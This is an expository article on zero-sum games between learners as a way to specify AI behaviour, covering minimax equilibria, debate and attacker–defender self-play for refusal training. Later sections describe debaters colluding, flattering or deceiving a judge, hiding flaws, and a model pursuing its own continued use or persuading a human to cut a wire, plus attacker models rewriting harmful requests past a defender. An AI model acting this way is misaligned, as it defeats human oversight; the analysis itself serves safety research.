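# Zero-sum games between two learners, with the minimax equilibrium as the intended behaviour of an AI system

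## What a zero-sum game between two learners is, and what its equilibrium requires

A zero-sum game is a game between two players whose payoffs always add to zero, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Chess is a familiar example. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) gives the example of ticket inspection, where the fine a caught fare evader pays is the inspector's gain, and the fare an uncaught evader keeps is the inspector's loss. In AI research the players are often learners, meaning models that change their behaviour during training according to the payoffs they receive. One learner might write code while the other looks for bugs in it. Some AI safety proposals deliberately set up such a game and define the intended behaviour as the way a perfect player would play it.

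A strategy, called a "policy" in a trained model, is a complete rule for how a player acts. A pure strategy settles every choice in advance, while a mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) presents the simplest zero-sum game as a table of numbers. One player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the number where they meet is the row player's gain and the column player's loss. When players randomise, each cares about the expected payoff. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

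The payoffs need to add to a constant, which does not have to be zero. For example, if each side's payoff is its probability of winning, p for one and 1 − p for the other, the payoffs add to one. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, treats such constant-sum games as effectively equivalent to zero-sum games. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change how that player ranks strategies.

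### A hider and a checker

Suppose a hider must leave one error in a piece of work with two parts, A and B, and a checker has time to inspect only one part. The checker scores 3 points for catching the error in A, 1 point for catching it in B, and 0 for missing it. The hider loses as many points as the checker scores.

| Payoff to the checker | Checker inspects A | Checker inspects B |
|---|---|---|
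| Error in A | 3 | 0 |
| Error in B | 0 | 1 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. If the checker always inspects A, the hider's best response is to use B. The checker then does best by switching to B, which sends the hider back to A, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. If both players are limited to pure strategies, the checker can guarantee itself only 0, while the hider can hold the checker to at most 1 by always using B. Neither player can guarantee itself the difference.

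The checker can close this gap by randomising, inspecting A with probability p and B otherwise. The hider then loses 3p on average for an error in A and 1 − p for an error in B. The hider will choose the error with the smaller expected loss, so the checker's guarantee is the smaller of 3p and 1 − p. Since 3p rises with p and 1 − p falls, the guarantee is largest when 3p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/4 and a guarantee of 3/4.

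If the hider puts the error in A with probability q, the checker earns on average 3q by inspecting A and 1 − q by inspecting B, and will choose the larger. The hider minimizes that larger payoff by again making the two equal, which gives q = 1/4 and a payoff of 3/4 to the checker.

So the checker can guarantee itself at least 3/4 whatever the hider does, and the hider can keep the checker from getting more than 3/4. This number is the value of the game. The two strategies form a minimax equilibrium, a pair in which each strategy guarantees its player the value. In two-player zero-sum games this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

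John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees meet in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write x for the mixed strategy of the player who wants the payoff high, y for that of the player who wants it low, and u(x, y) for the expected payoff. The minimax theorem then reads:

**max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]**

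The left side is what the first player can secure against the worst possible reply, and the right side is what the second player can hold the first to. The left never exceeds the right, because the first player cannot secure more than the second can hold them to. Equality is harder to prove, but von Stengel does it in a few lines using linear programming, the mathematics of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The checker looks for the largest v with 3p ≥ v and 1 − p ≥ v, and the hider looks for the smallest v with 3q ≤ v and 1 − q ≤ v. Each problem is the "dual" of the other, and by a standard theorem, a linear program and its dual have the same optimum whenever both have feasible solutions.

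The theorem assumes that each player has finitely many pure strategies. Without that assumption, a game may have no value, as happens in some games where each player picks a number between 0 and 1. A model that writes text of bounded length from a fixed vocabulary has an enormous but finite number of pure strategies, so the theorem covers the games in question here. It applies less directly to the neural networks that play them, because it allows every possible mixture of strategies, and a network of a given size can produce only some of them.

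The checker looks at A only a quarter of the time, although a catch there is worth three times as much. If the payoff for a catch in A rises from 3 to 9, the same calculation (9p = 1 − p) has the checker looking there even less, one time in ten. The hider also chooses A less often, one time in ten instead of one in four, so the share of rounds with an uncaught error in A falls from 3/16 to 9/100. The higher payoff protects A by deterring the hider. A designer who raised it to get more inspection of A would get less, and would find this out only by working through the equilibrium.

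An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against every opponent, but it may earn less against a weak opponent than another strategy would. Against a careless hider who uses A half the time, the equilibrium checker still earns 3/4, while a checker who always inspected A would earn 3/2.

### What a flawed strategy gives away

Suppose the checker inspects A half the time instead. The hider now loses 3/2 on average from an error in A and 1/2 from an error in B, so a best-responding hider always uses B, and the checker's expected payoff drops to 1/2. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains relative to the value of the game, which here is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. A hider who splits evenly between A and B is more exploitable than the checker who does so, because a best-responding checker always inspects A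 and gets 3/2 on average, making the hider's exploitability 3/2 − 3/4 = 3/4.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, scores the pair as a whole by taking what a best response would earn against the second player and subtracting what the first player earns against a best response. For the two even splitters, the score is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, the sum of their exploitabilities. Trained models cannot be expected to play perfectly, so the usual target is an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a stated small amount by changing alone. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, write that amount as ε and call such a pair an ε-equilibrium.

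The checker's weakness shows only against an opponent that looks for it, not in the score the two players get against each other. When both split evenly, the checker earns 1 on average, which looks excellent because it is above the value of 3/4. Against the equilibrium hider, the same checker earns exactly 3/4, but so would any checker, because that hider makes both parts equally worth inspecting.

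### Moves in sequence, and who commits first

Games between models usually run over several turns. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, notes that a game with finitely many moves reduces to a game with one move each, in which each player picks a master plan for the whole game. The minimax theorem still applies, now to the plans. However, the number of plans grows fast. Ten decision points with two options each make 1,024 plans. Zhang and Sandholm therefore work with the tree of positions. They group the positions that a player cannot tell apart into "information sets", and a strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set.

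In the hider and checker game, the hider moves first, but the checker cannot tell whether the error is in A or in B. The two positions therefore belong to one information set, and the game is the same as if both players had moved at once. Changing what either player knows would change the value. If the checker could see the error, it would always catch it, so the hider would settle for B and the value would rise to 1. If the hider knew in advance which part the checker would inspect, it could push the value down to 0.

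In a leader–follower equilibrium, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other best-responds to it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a use of this idea at Los Angeles airport, where a system called ARMOR places police checkpoints and assigns dog patrols. ARMOR is based on the assumption that attackers watch the patrols before they choose a target. Such an attacker learns the mixed strategy, meaning how often the police cover each terminal, but not where the dogs will be on a given day.

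If the checker commits first, the checker gets the left side of von Neumann's equation, and if the hider commits first, the checker gets the right side. The two are equal, so the order of commitment does not change the value of a finite zero-sum game. The checker can announce that it will check A a quarter of the time and still earn 3/4. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe the value as an amount that a player can guarantee even when the opponent knows the strategy. This property is attractive for a safety design. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the possibility that AI systems could make credible commitments by sharing parts of their code or reasoning. If the game really is zero-sum, an opponent gains nothing from reading an equilibrium strategy, as long as it cannot also predict the random draws.

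The result requires mixed strategies. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from drawing a pure strategy at random and committing to that, since in the second case the follower sees the draw. With pure commitments in the hider and checker game, the checker gets 0 as leader and 1 as follower.

It is just as essential that the payoffs cancel. Conitzer works through a general-sum game, meaning one in which payoffs need not add to zero and both players can gain or lose together:

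| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both players move at once, Up is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so the column player plays Left and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player prefers Right and the row player gets 2. If the row player can commit to playing Down just over half the time, Right is still the better reply, and the row player's payoff approaches 2.5. The same table therefore has three different solutions, depending on whether the row player can commit and to what. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the security games behind deployed systems are also general-sum, because attackers and defenders do not value targets in exactly opposite ways. In finite two-player zero-sum games, by contrast, the competing definitions of a solution all agree. Equilibrium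 strategies in these games are also interchangeable, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

### The equilibrium as a specification

The usual way to train a model is to have a person or program assign a reward to each output, which works as long as the scorer can recognise a good one. To train with a zero-sum game, the designer instead writes a payoff for two learners and defines the intended behaviour as whatever the equilibrium strategy does. The payoff table and a competent hider are enough for the checker to learn to inspect A a quarter of the time, even if nobody tells it to or knows that this is the right figure.

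Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, brought this idea into AI safety with a zero-sum game in which two agents argue before a human judge. They hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and, separately, that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would approximately find such equilibria. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version of the first hope. Under a suitable judging procedure, the player who argues for a correct answer has a strategy, computable within a time limit, that secures a fixed chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The paper offers this as a justification for training by self-play. The existence of such a strategy is a reason to want the equilibrium, but it does not show that training will find it.

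Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say that a developer who wants to argue that a debate-trained system is safe must separately show that training reached an approximate equilibrium and that in any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. The argument also includes the claims that the error rate stays low in deployment and that the remaining errors cannot add up to disaster. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. The alignment team at UK AISI attributes much of the difficulty to getting from training to equilibrium, because the team's theoretical guarantees describe equilibria and a training run that has stabilised may not have reached one.

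The same idea can start from the behaviour one wants to prevent. *Unexploitable search* considers a model that gives good answers but chooses among them to serve a hidden aim, and calls for a game whose approximate equilibria rule this out. The target can also be a leader–follower equilibrium instead of a simultaneous-move one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a verifier to judge solutions from a "helpful" prover and a "sneaky" one, and proves that the verifier has the desired properties exactly when the players are in a leader–follower equilibrium with the verifier leading. The helpful prover and the verifier both do well when the verifier accepts correct work, so the game is not zero-sum and the paper has to specify who leads.

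A designer who takes this route needs to prove that every equilibrium behaves well, not just one, which is why the word "all" matters in Irving and colleagues' hope. Although a zero-sum game has a unique value, it often has more than one equilibrium strategy for a player. Suppose the hider could also leave a misleading comment beside the error, and the payoff did not depend on comments. Any habit about comments would then be compatible with equilibrium, including habits the designer would hate.

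The approach leaves the designer with four jobs, in this order:

1. **Check that the game is zero-sum.** The payoffs that the learners actually pursue have to cancel. If they do not, the minimax theorem no longer applies and the two may do better by coordinating their play at the designer's expense.
2. **Write the payoff.** Every equilibrium, and every approximate equilibrium close enough to be a realistic result of training, has to show the intended behaviour. What that takes differs between resisting attacks, answering honestly and choosing unpredictably among good answers.
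3. **Train the pair.** Two learners that keep adapting to each other can circle for ever, as the hider and checker did with pure strategies, so the training method has to bring them near the equilibrium.
4. **Test the result.** Scores between the two trained players cannot reveal exploitability, so somebody has to search for a best response against each of them and see how much it gains.

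## Checking that the two players cannot gain by cooperating

The hider and the checker cannot both gain by cooperating, even if they agree on a plan before the game and use a shared coin to coordinate their moves. If the checker's expected payoff is z, the hider's is −z, so any plan that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's by the same amount. This holds whatever the players are like and however they learn.

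Designers want the game to be zero-sum because two models that train together might otherwise collude by settling on joint behaviour that benefits both at the expense of the designer's aim. If the payoffs leave no joint gain, the models have no incentive to do this. Several other guarantees follow, but they all depend on the payoffs actually cancelling out.

### Which payoff tables pass

The players also cannot both gain in a constant-sum game, even if one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that these are the only two-player games in which every change of mixed strategies that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's. Game theorists had repeated this claim for decades without a proof. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*,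 extended it to games with infinitely many strategies, provided that expected payoffs are linear in each player's mixing probabilities.

The forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* plots each outcome of a game as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the game meets the condition, all the points lie on a single downward-sloping straight line.

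It is not enough that the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders. This table comes from a textbook chapter, *Strictly Competitive Games*:

| Payoffs (row, column) | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |

Of any two cells, the row player prefers the one the column player likes less, so no switch from one cell to another can help both. But the two payoffs add to 7 in five cells and to 6 in the other, so the payoff pairs do not all lie on one line. Suppose the row player plays Bottom while the column player splits evenly between Left and Middle. The row player then averages 4 and the column player 2.5. If the row player switches to Top and the column player plays Middle three-quarters of the time and Right otherwise, their averages rise to 4.25 and 2.75, so both gain a quarter of a point.

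This mistake is easy to make with graded scores. Suppose an attacker earns 1 point for a mild failure and 10 for a severe one, while the defender loses 1 and 5. The two rank the outcomes in opposite orders, but both would prefer a 15% chance of a severe failure, with no failure otherwise, to a guaranteed mild one. Computing one score and giving it to the players with opposite signs avoids this problem.

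### No equilibrium to bargain over

In the game Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Going to either event together is an equilibrium. If each person goes to the event they prefer, they end up apart, so they have something to negotiate. Two players in a zero-sum game do not have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

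For the proof, let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria, and let u be the first player's payoff, which the second player tries to minimize.

1. Against y, the first player can do no better than x, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y).
2. Against x′, the second player can do no better than y′, so u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).
3. The same two steps with the equilibria swapped give u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).
4. The chain has come back to where it started, so all four numbers are equal.

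The pair (x, y′) combines the first player's strategy from one equilibrium with the second player's strategy from the other. Against y′, no strategy earns the first player more than x′ does, and x earns the same. Against x, no strategy holds the first player to a lower payoff than y does, and y′ holds them to the same payoff. So (x, y′) is also an equilibrium. If two training runs had both reached equilibrium, a developer could therefore pair the attacker from one with the defender from the other, and the new pair would also be in equilibrium.

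### Coordinated play earns nothing extra

Two learners can coordinate without exchanging messages because both respond to the same history of play. The relevant concept is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint and possibly coordinated distribution of play in which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed strategy. *Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) contrasts it with the stricter correlated equilibrium, in which a player can see its recommended move before deciding whether to follow it.

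Rock, paper, scissors shows the difference. Suppose two players coordinate so that they never tie and use each of the six remaining pairs of signs equally often. Each player averages 0, and a player who switched to always showing the same sign would also average 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter, because a player about to show rock knows that the other will show paper or scissors, and would do better with scissors.

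Coarse correlated equilibria matter here because learning algorithms can reach them. A learner's hindsight regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed strategy throughout. If both learners have little regret per round after a long run, neither would have gained much per round by switching to a fixed strategy, so the record of their joint play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

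In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player's average payoff equals the value of the game in all of these equilibria. Let w be the first player's average payoff under the coordinated play. Let x̄ be the mixed strategy that uses each of the first player's moves as often as the coordinated play does, and define ȳ the same way for the second player.

1. If the first player leaves for a fixed strategy x′, the second player's moves keep their frequencies but no longer track the first player's. The first player then earns u(x′, ȳ), which by definition is at most w.
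2. In the same way, if the second player leaves for y′, the first player earns u(x̄, y′), which is at least w.
3. So ȳ by itself holds the first player to w, and x̄ by itself guarantees w. That makes w the value, and x̄ and ȳ form an equilibrium even when the players choose independently.

For the approximate version, suppose each player could gain up to e by leaving. By step 1, no deviation gives the first player more than w + e, and by step 2, the pair (x̄, ȳ) gives the first player at least w − e, so the first player can gain at most 2e by deviating. The same holds for the second player. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, prove this for games that move through a series of states, and call it equilibrium collapse. If each learner's average regret is 0.01, their average payoff is within 0.01 of the value, and x̄ and ȳ are an equilibrium to within 0.02.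 The result applies to play averaged over the whole run, and the final models may play differently.

### Threats and promises have nothing to work with

Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because players can reward and punish each other later. Results in game theory known as folk theorems show, roughly, that patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than they can guarantee alone. If one player breaks the arrangement, the other holds that player down to the guaranteed amount from then on.

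In a zero-sum game, every feasible pair of payoffs has the form (z, −z). The first player can guarantee itself v, the value of the game, so it accepts an agreement only if z is at least v. The second can guarantee itself −v, so it accepts only if −z is at least −v, which means z is at most v. The only pair acceptable to both is therefore (v, −v), which they would get without an agreement. A threat by the second player has no effect, because the worst it can do is hold the first to v. The second player would also lose by keeping a promise to give the first more than v.

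The argument requires both players to give the same weight to later rounds. Suppose the first player multiplies a payoff in the next round by 0.9 and the second multiplies it by 0.5. A deal that lowers z by 1 now and raises it by 1.5 next round is then worth −1 + 1.35 = 0.35 to the first player and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the second. Both would accept it, even though their payoffs cancel in every round. A designer should therefore train both learners with the same discount factor, the number that sets how much later rewards count.

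### What two sellers can do instead

Unlike the players in a zero-sum game, two competing sellers can both gain by raising prices together. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) asked which kinds of learner can learn to collude like this. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, two pricing programs had captured roughly 70% of the extra profit available from collusion. The programs were trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

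In the simplest version of their market, production costs nothing and every buyer must buy from one of the two sellers. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller gets a fraction 1/(1 + e^(p − r)) of the buyers, where e is about 2.718. If they charge the same price, each gets half the buyers. At the competitive equilibrium, both sellers charge 2 and each earns 1 per round.

Nisan and Zerah proved that learners with vanishing hindsight regret can sustain prices as high as one likes. In their construction, both sellers charge the same price every round, usually a moderate one and occasionally a very high one. With prices of 3 and 21, charged with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, each seller earns 7/8 × 1.5 + 1/8 × 10.5 = 2.625 per round, more than two and a half times the competitive profit. Yet neither would have done better with a single fixed price. A price a little under 3 undercuts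 the rival in most rounds but forgoes the high price in the rare expensive ones, and earns about 1.7. The best fixed price is about 18, which undercuts the rival only in the expensive rounds and earns about 2.1. So neither seller has any regret, even though buyers pay more than they would under competition.

The theorem shows only that such learners exist, and typical ones may not behave this way. When Nisan and Zerah ran two classical low-regret algorithms for a million rounds in a version of the market where buyers could also decline to buy, prices settled at the competitive level. They traced this to a property they call domination-avoiding, which means that a learner almost never plays an action if some other single action would have earned more in almost every past round. Two such learners cannot sustain the scheme above. They first drop the price of 21, because 20 would have earned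 more in every round, whether the rival charged 3 or 21. Once both have dropped 21, a price of 2.9 earns more than 3 in every remaining round, and the undercutting continues down to about 2. Nisan and Zerah proved that on a grid of prices with spacing ε, two domination-avoiding learners end up within 2ε of the competitive price almost all the time.

The class is broad and includes algorithms that keep their "internal" regret low, meaning they would have gained little by replacing one action with another every time they played it. It does not include Q-learners, because they also weigh future rewards. A Q-learner can learn that undercutting today leads to a price war tomorrow, and so pass up the immediate gain. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, and expect sufficiently clever agents to fall outside the class and be able to collude.

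That is a strong reason to put the safeguard in the payoffs instead of the learning algorithm. A designer who trains two capable models in a general-sum game has to hope they are too short-sighted to cooperate, which becomes less likely as they improve. If the payoffs sum to zero, foresight does not help the models collude, because no deal benefits both.

### Opponents the learner has never met

The example of the two sellers also shows how little an equilibrium strategy may guarantee against an unfamiliar opponent. A seller who charges the competitive price of 2 earns 1 against a rival who does the same. If the rival gives its product away, the seller earns only 2/(1 + e²), or about 0.24. Equilibrium reasoning would not predict this, because the rival earns nothing by it, but the seller has no protection if it happens.

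In a zero-sum game, by contrast, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent, because the opponent's best response is also the one that lowers the player's payoff most. This guarantee matters for a model that will face attackers who did not take part in its training.

An approximate equilibrium gives a slightly weaker guarantee. If neither player can gain more than e by changing strategy alone, the first player must be getting at least v − e, since otherwise switching to a strategy that guarantees v would gain more than e. The second player can lower this by at most another e by changing strategy, so the first player's strategy guarantees at least v − 2e against any opponent.

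The guarantee covers only moves that the game allowed. An attacker who can send images to a model trained in a text-only game is playing a different game, so the value of the training game does not limit the damage. The guarantee also concerns only expected payoff, so it protects the designer's aim only as far as the payoff measures that aim.

### What the payoff does not settle

As with the hider's misleading comments, the payoff does not determine choices that don't affect it, or which of several equilibria the players reach. Those depend instead on the starting weights, the order of the training data or some small side effect of the training method. Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, a player can drift from one to another without either player losing anything.

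A designer who cares about such a choice has to make the payoff depend on it or control it by other means. Leaving it alone is risky because even the slightest shared interest between the players then affects the choice, as a short calculation shows.

### When the players share part of their payoff

Any pair of payoffs can be written as z + c for the first player and −z + c for the second, where z is half their difference and c is half their sum. The term c is a shared interest because changing it raises or lowers both payoffs equally. If a joint move changes z by d and c by D, the first player's payoff changes by D + d and the second's by D − d. Both players gain exactly when D is greater than the absolute value of d.

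The players can therefore collude wherever they find a move that affects their shared interest more than it affects the contest between them. If a move does not affect the contest, d is 0 and any positive D is enough. Developers can introduce shared terms unintentionally, for example by rewarding both players for good formatting.

An example from an online discussion of AI safety debate shows how a sensible-looking rule creates a shared term. One debater has noticed a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other's answer. Exposing it would add 5% to the debater's chance of winning but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose that the debater wins half the time if it stays silent. If it exposes the flaw, the judge is too confused to reach a verdict in 10% of debates, and the debater wins 55% of the rest. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0.

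| Payoffs (debater, opponent) | Confusion counts as a draw, ½ each | Confusion counts as a loss for both |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Expose the flaw | 0.545, 0.455 | 0.495, 0.405 |

If the game is a draw when the judge is confused, the payoffs always add to 1 and the debater exposes the flaw. If both players lose instead, the debater does slightly better by hiding the flaw, and the opponent does much better. In the formula, hiding the flaw lowers the debater's contest term by 0.045 (d = −0.045) but raises the shared term by 0.05, for a net gain of 0.005. If the risk of confusion were below one in eleven, the debater would still expose the flaw.

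A rule that rewards both debaters when both propose a good solution creates the same kind of trade-off. It undermines debate as a way of finding flaws, because each debater needs an incentive to expose whatever the other has hidden. Such a rule might still improve an ordinary human discussion or suit other uses of argument between models.

A designer can detect this failure by logging the sum of the two payoffs during training and checking whether it changes, since it should stay constant. If the debaters in the example learned to hide such flaws, their average total would rise from 0.9 to 1 and the judge would be confused less often. Someone who did not know what to look for might mistake both changes for progress.

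### When the judge or a third player pays

The sellers in the pricing game gained at the expense of the buyers, who weren't players. The judge of a debate can be in the same position. If the judge scores each debater separately, both can gain by flattering the judge or making both answers look impressive. A designer can prevent this by asking the judge for a single number s between 0 and 1, then giving one debater a reward of s and the other 1 − s. The total is then always 1, however badly they mislead the judge. One debater may still gain by deceiving the judge, but the other then has a reason to expose the deception.

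Two players can still gain by cooperating when the third party is counted as a player and all three payoffs add to zero. Kalogiannis and Panageas give an example in which the third player has only one possible move and always receives whatever makes the sum zero. Each of the other two can take a reward of 1/20 at each step, but if both take it at once, they end up in a state where each loses 1/2. By coordinating so that exactly one of them takes it each time, they earn 1/20 each on average, and the third player loses 1/10. If they took it just as often without coordinating, each would lose 13/160. The coordinated play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but if each player independently plays their part of it, the result is not an equilibrium. The guarantees for two players therefore do not automatically hold when a designer adds a third learner, such as a judge that trains on its own reward.

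### When the learners want something other than the payoff

So far we have assumed that each learner wants exactly what the payoff table gives it. Participants in the same online discussion pointed out that training might not produce this. Suppose that whenever one debater wins, a human presses a button and a current flows through a wire. Since these events always occur together in training, one learner might come to want the button pressed while the other comes to want no current in the wire. These goals are exact opposites in every training episode. But if the two learners persuade the human to cut the wire and then hold down the button, both get what they want. The logged payoffs would not reveal this possibility, because the shared term is zero in every situation that training covers.

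Two players with perfectly opposed goals may still both want to cooperate if they hold different beliefs. If one person thinks a sweet is chocolate and an enemy thinks it is poison, both will want the first person to eat it. Suppose one learner gives an event a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.3, and they can arrange for z to rise by 1 if the event happens and fall by 1 if it does not. The first then expects to gain 0.6 and the second expects to gain 0.4. Two overconfident debaters could do something similar by steering the argument towards a side issue on which each expects the judge to take its side.

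One reply is to use two copies of the same model. Copies start with the same beliefs and the same idea of what winning means, which removes most of these cases. They might still diverge during a long debate as they see and write different things. Copies are also evenly matched in skill, which debate requires.

This remedy works only if each copy wants to win for itself. If the model has instead learned to care about some state of the world, such as its own continued use, both copies want the same thing, even though the designer meant their interests to be opposed. Such a model might debate well for as long as this served its purpose, so good performance in the game would not rule out such a goal.

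The participants disagreed about whether the opponent could guard against such dangers. One hoped that in a perfectly zero-sum game at least one player would have a reason to oppose any strange outcome and could block it, for instance by protecting the human from the other's manipulation. Another agreed that the opponent could counter misleading arguments within the debate, but thought it a mistake to rely on the opponent to stop a model from acting outside it. A single model could also pose that danger, so developers would need to deal with it before setting up the game. The second position is more convincing, because the opponent has a reason to resist only if the learners' actual goals are directly opposed, and a model with a goal outside the game does not meet that condition.

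## Setting the payoff for an attacker and a defender

A zero-sum payoff is better suited to training a model to resist attacks than to most other purposes, because the attacker already wants what the defender has to prevent. The designer still has to decide what counts as a win, and a poor choice can produce a defender that refuses every request or one that is safe only on the prompts its opponent sends.

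*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a game of this kind, Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both sides. Each round starts from a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. As the attacker, the model rewrites the seed to try to get a harmful request past the defender or make a benign one look suspicious. As the defender, the model answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed. The model reasons privately in each role before it writes. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

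The defender's score has two parts. It gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the same total with the sign reversed. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use this two-part payoff in a related system and set the amounts at 1 and 0.5, which gives the following scores:

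| Defender's score | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless reply that is not a refusal | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With these amounts, every harmless reply scores above zero and every harmful one below, because the harm part is worth more than the refusal part. If the refusal part were worth 2, a harmful answer to a benign prompt would score +1 and a refusal of the same prompt would score −1.

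### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. Their Theorem 1 uses a simpler payoff than the table, with −1 for an unsafe reply and a score between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the players are in equilibrium, but the defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is also −1.
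3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching, so the players were not in equilibrium.

Step 3 requires that a refusal never score below zero. Liu and colleagues give a refusal a score of zero, treating it as safe but unhelpful, though any higher score would also work. The table meets this condition because its lowest score for a refusal is 0.5.

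"Safe" here means safe according to the classifier. If the classifier labels a harmful prompt as benign and also misses the harm in the reply, the defender receives the highest reward. The attacker gets no reward for exposing these errors, so the game does not correct them. The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much harm a random defender can still do

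Step 2 assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Language models usually draw their replies at random, so a defender might answer the same prompt sometimes harmfully and sometimes safely. The following bound on how often this can happen is an original calculation, not from either paper.

Take a prompt that the attacker does not use at equilibrium. Suppose the defender answers it harmfully with probability p, which costs L, and otherwise gives a good safe reply, which earns s. Its average score on this prompt is (1 − p)s − pL. If that were below the value of the game, v, the attacker would gain by switching to this prompt. Equilibrium therefore requires (1 − p)s − pL ≥ v, which rearranges to:

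**p ≤ (s − v) / (s + L)**

With s = L = 1 and v = 0, the probability of harm can be as high as one half. With L = 100, the limit falls to about 1%. A designer can therefore shrink the gap by increasing the penalty for harm, but this also makes the defender more cautious about every doubtful prompt.

The gap exists only on prompts that the attacker does not use. If the defender gave harmful replies to prompts that the attacker does use, it could raise its payoff by replacing them with safe ones, so it would not be in equilibrium. There is no gap if every prompt has a safe reply worth the same amount, because v then equals s. The gap appears when some prompts are harder for the defender than others, because the attacker concentrates on those and leaves the rest untested.

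Suppose, for instance, that the attacker can write prompts so ambiguous that the defender cannot tell which kind of seed they came from. By the scores in the table, a defender that refuses half of these prompts and answers the rest harmlessly averages 1 on either kind of seed. On a plainly harmful prompt, the defender scores 1.5 for refusing and −1.5 for a harmful reply. The defender could therefore reply harmfully to a plainly harmful prompt with a probability of up to (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 + 1.5), or one in six, before the attacker would do better by sending that prompt than an ambiguous one.

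In an approximate equilibrium, where either player might still gain up to e by switching strategies, the limit on the probability rises to (s − v + 2e)/(s + L), because the defender is guaranteed only v − 2e. If s, v and the harm cost L are all 1.5, an e of 0.1 raises the limit from zero to 6.7%.

### Requiring a best response to every prompt

Wen and colleagues close this gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They also assume that every prompt has some fallback reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least zero.

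The best available score on any prompt is then at least zero. A best response cannot give any probability to a reply that scores less than the best one, because moving that probability to the best reply would raise the average score. Every reply the defender might give therefore scores at least zero, which makes it safe by their definition. This is stronger than safety on average, which is how they read the guarantee in Theorem 1.

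The proof does not use the attacker's payoff, so it would also work in a general-sum game. In effect, it shows that a defender that maximises its payoff on every prompt is safe, provided that a safe answer exists. The hard part is producing such a defender. MAGIC trains the defender for 15 steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker for 15 steps against a frozen defender, and so on. A prompt that the attacker never tries contributes nothing to these updates. Good behaviour on that prompt has to carry over from other prompts, and neither theorem shows that it will.

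### Why the attacker also needs benign prompts

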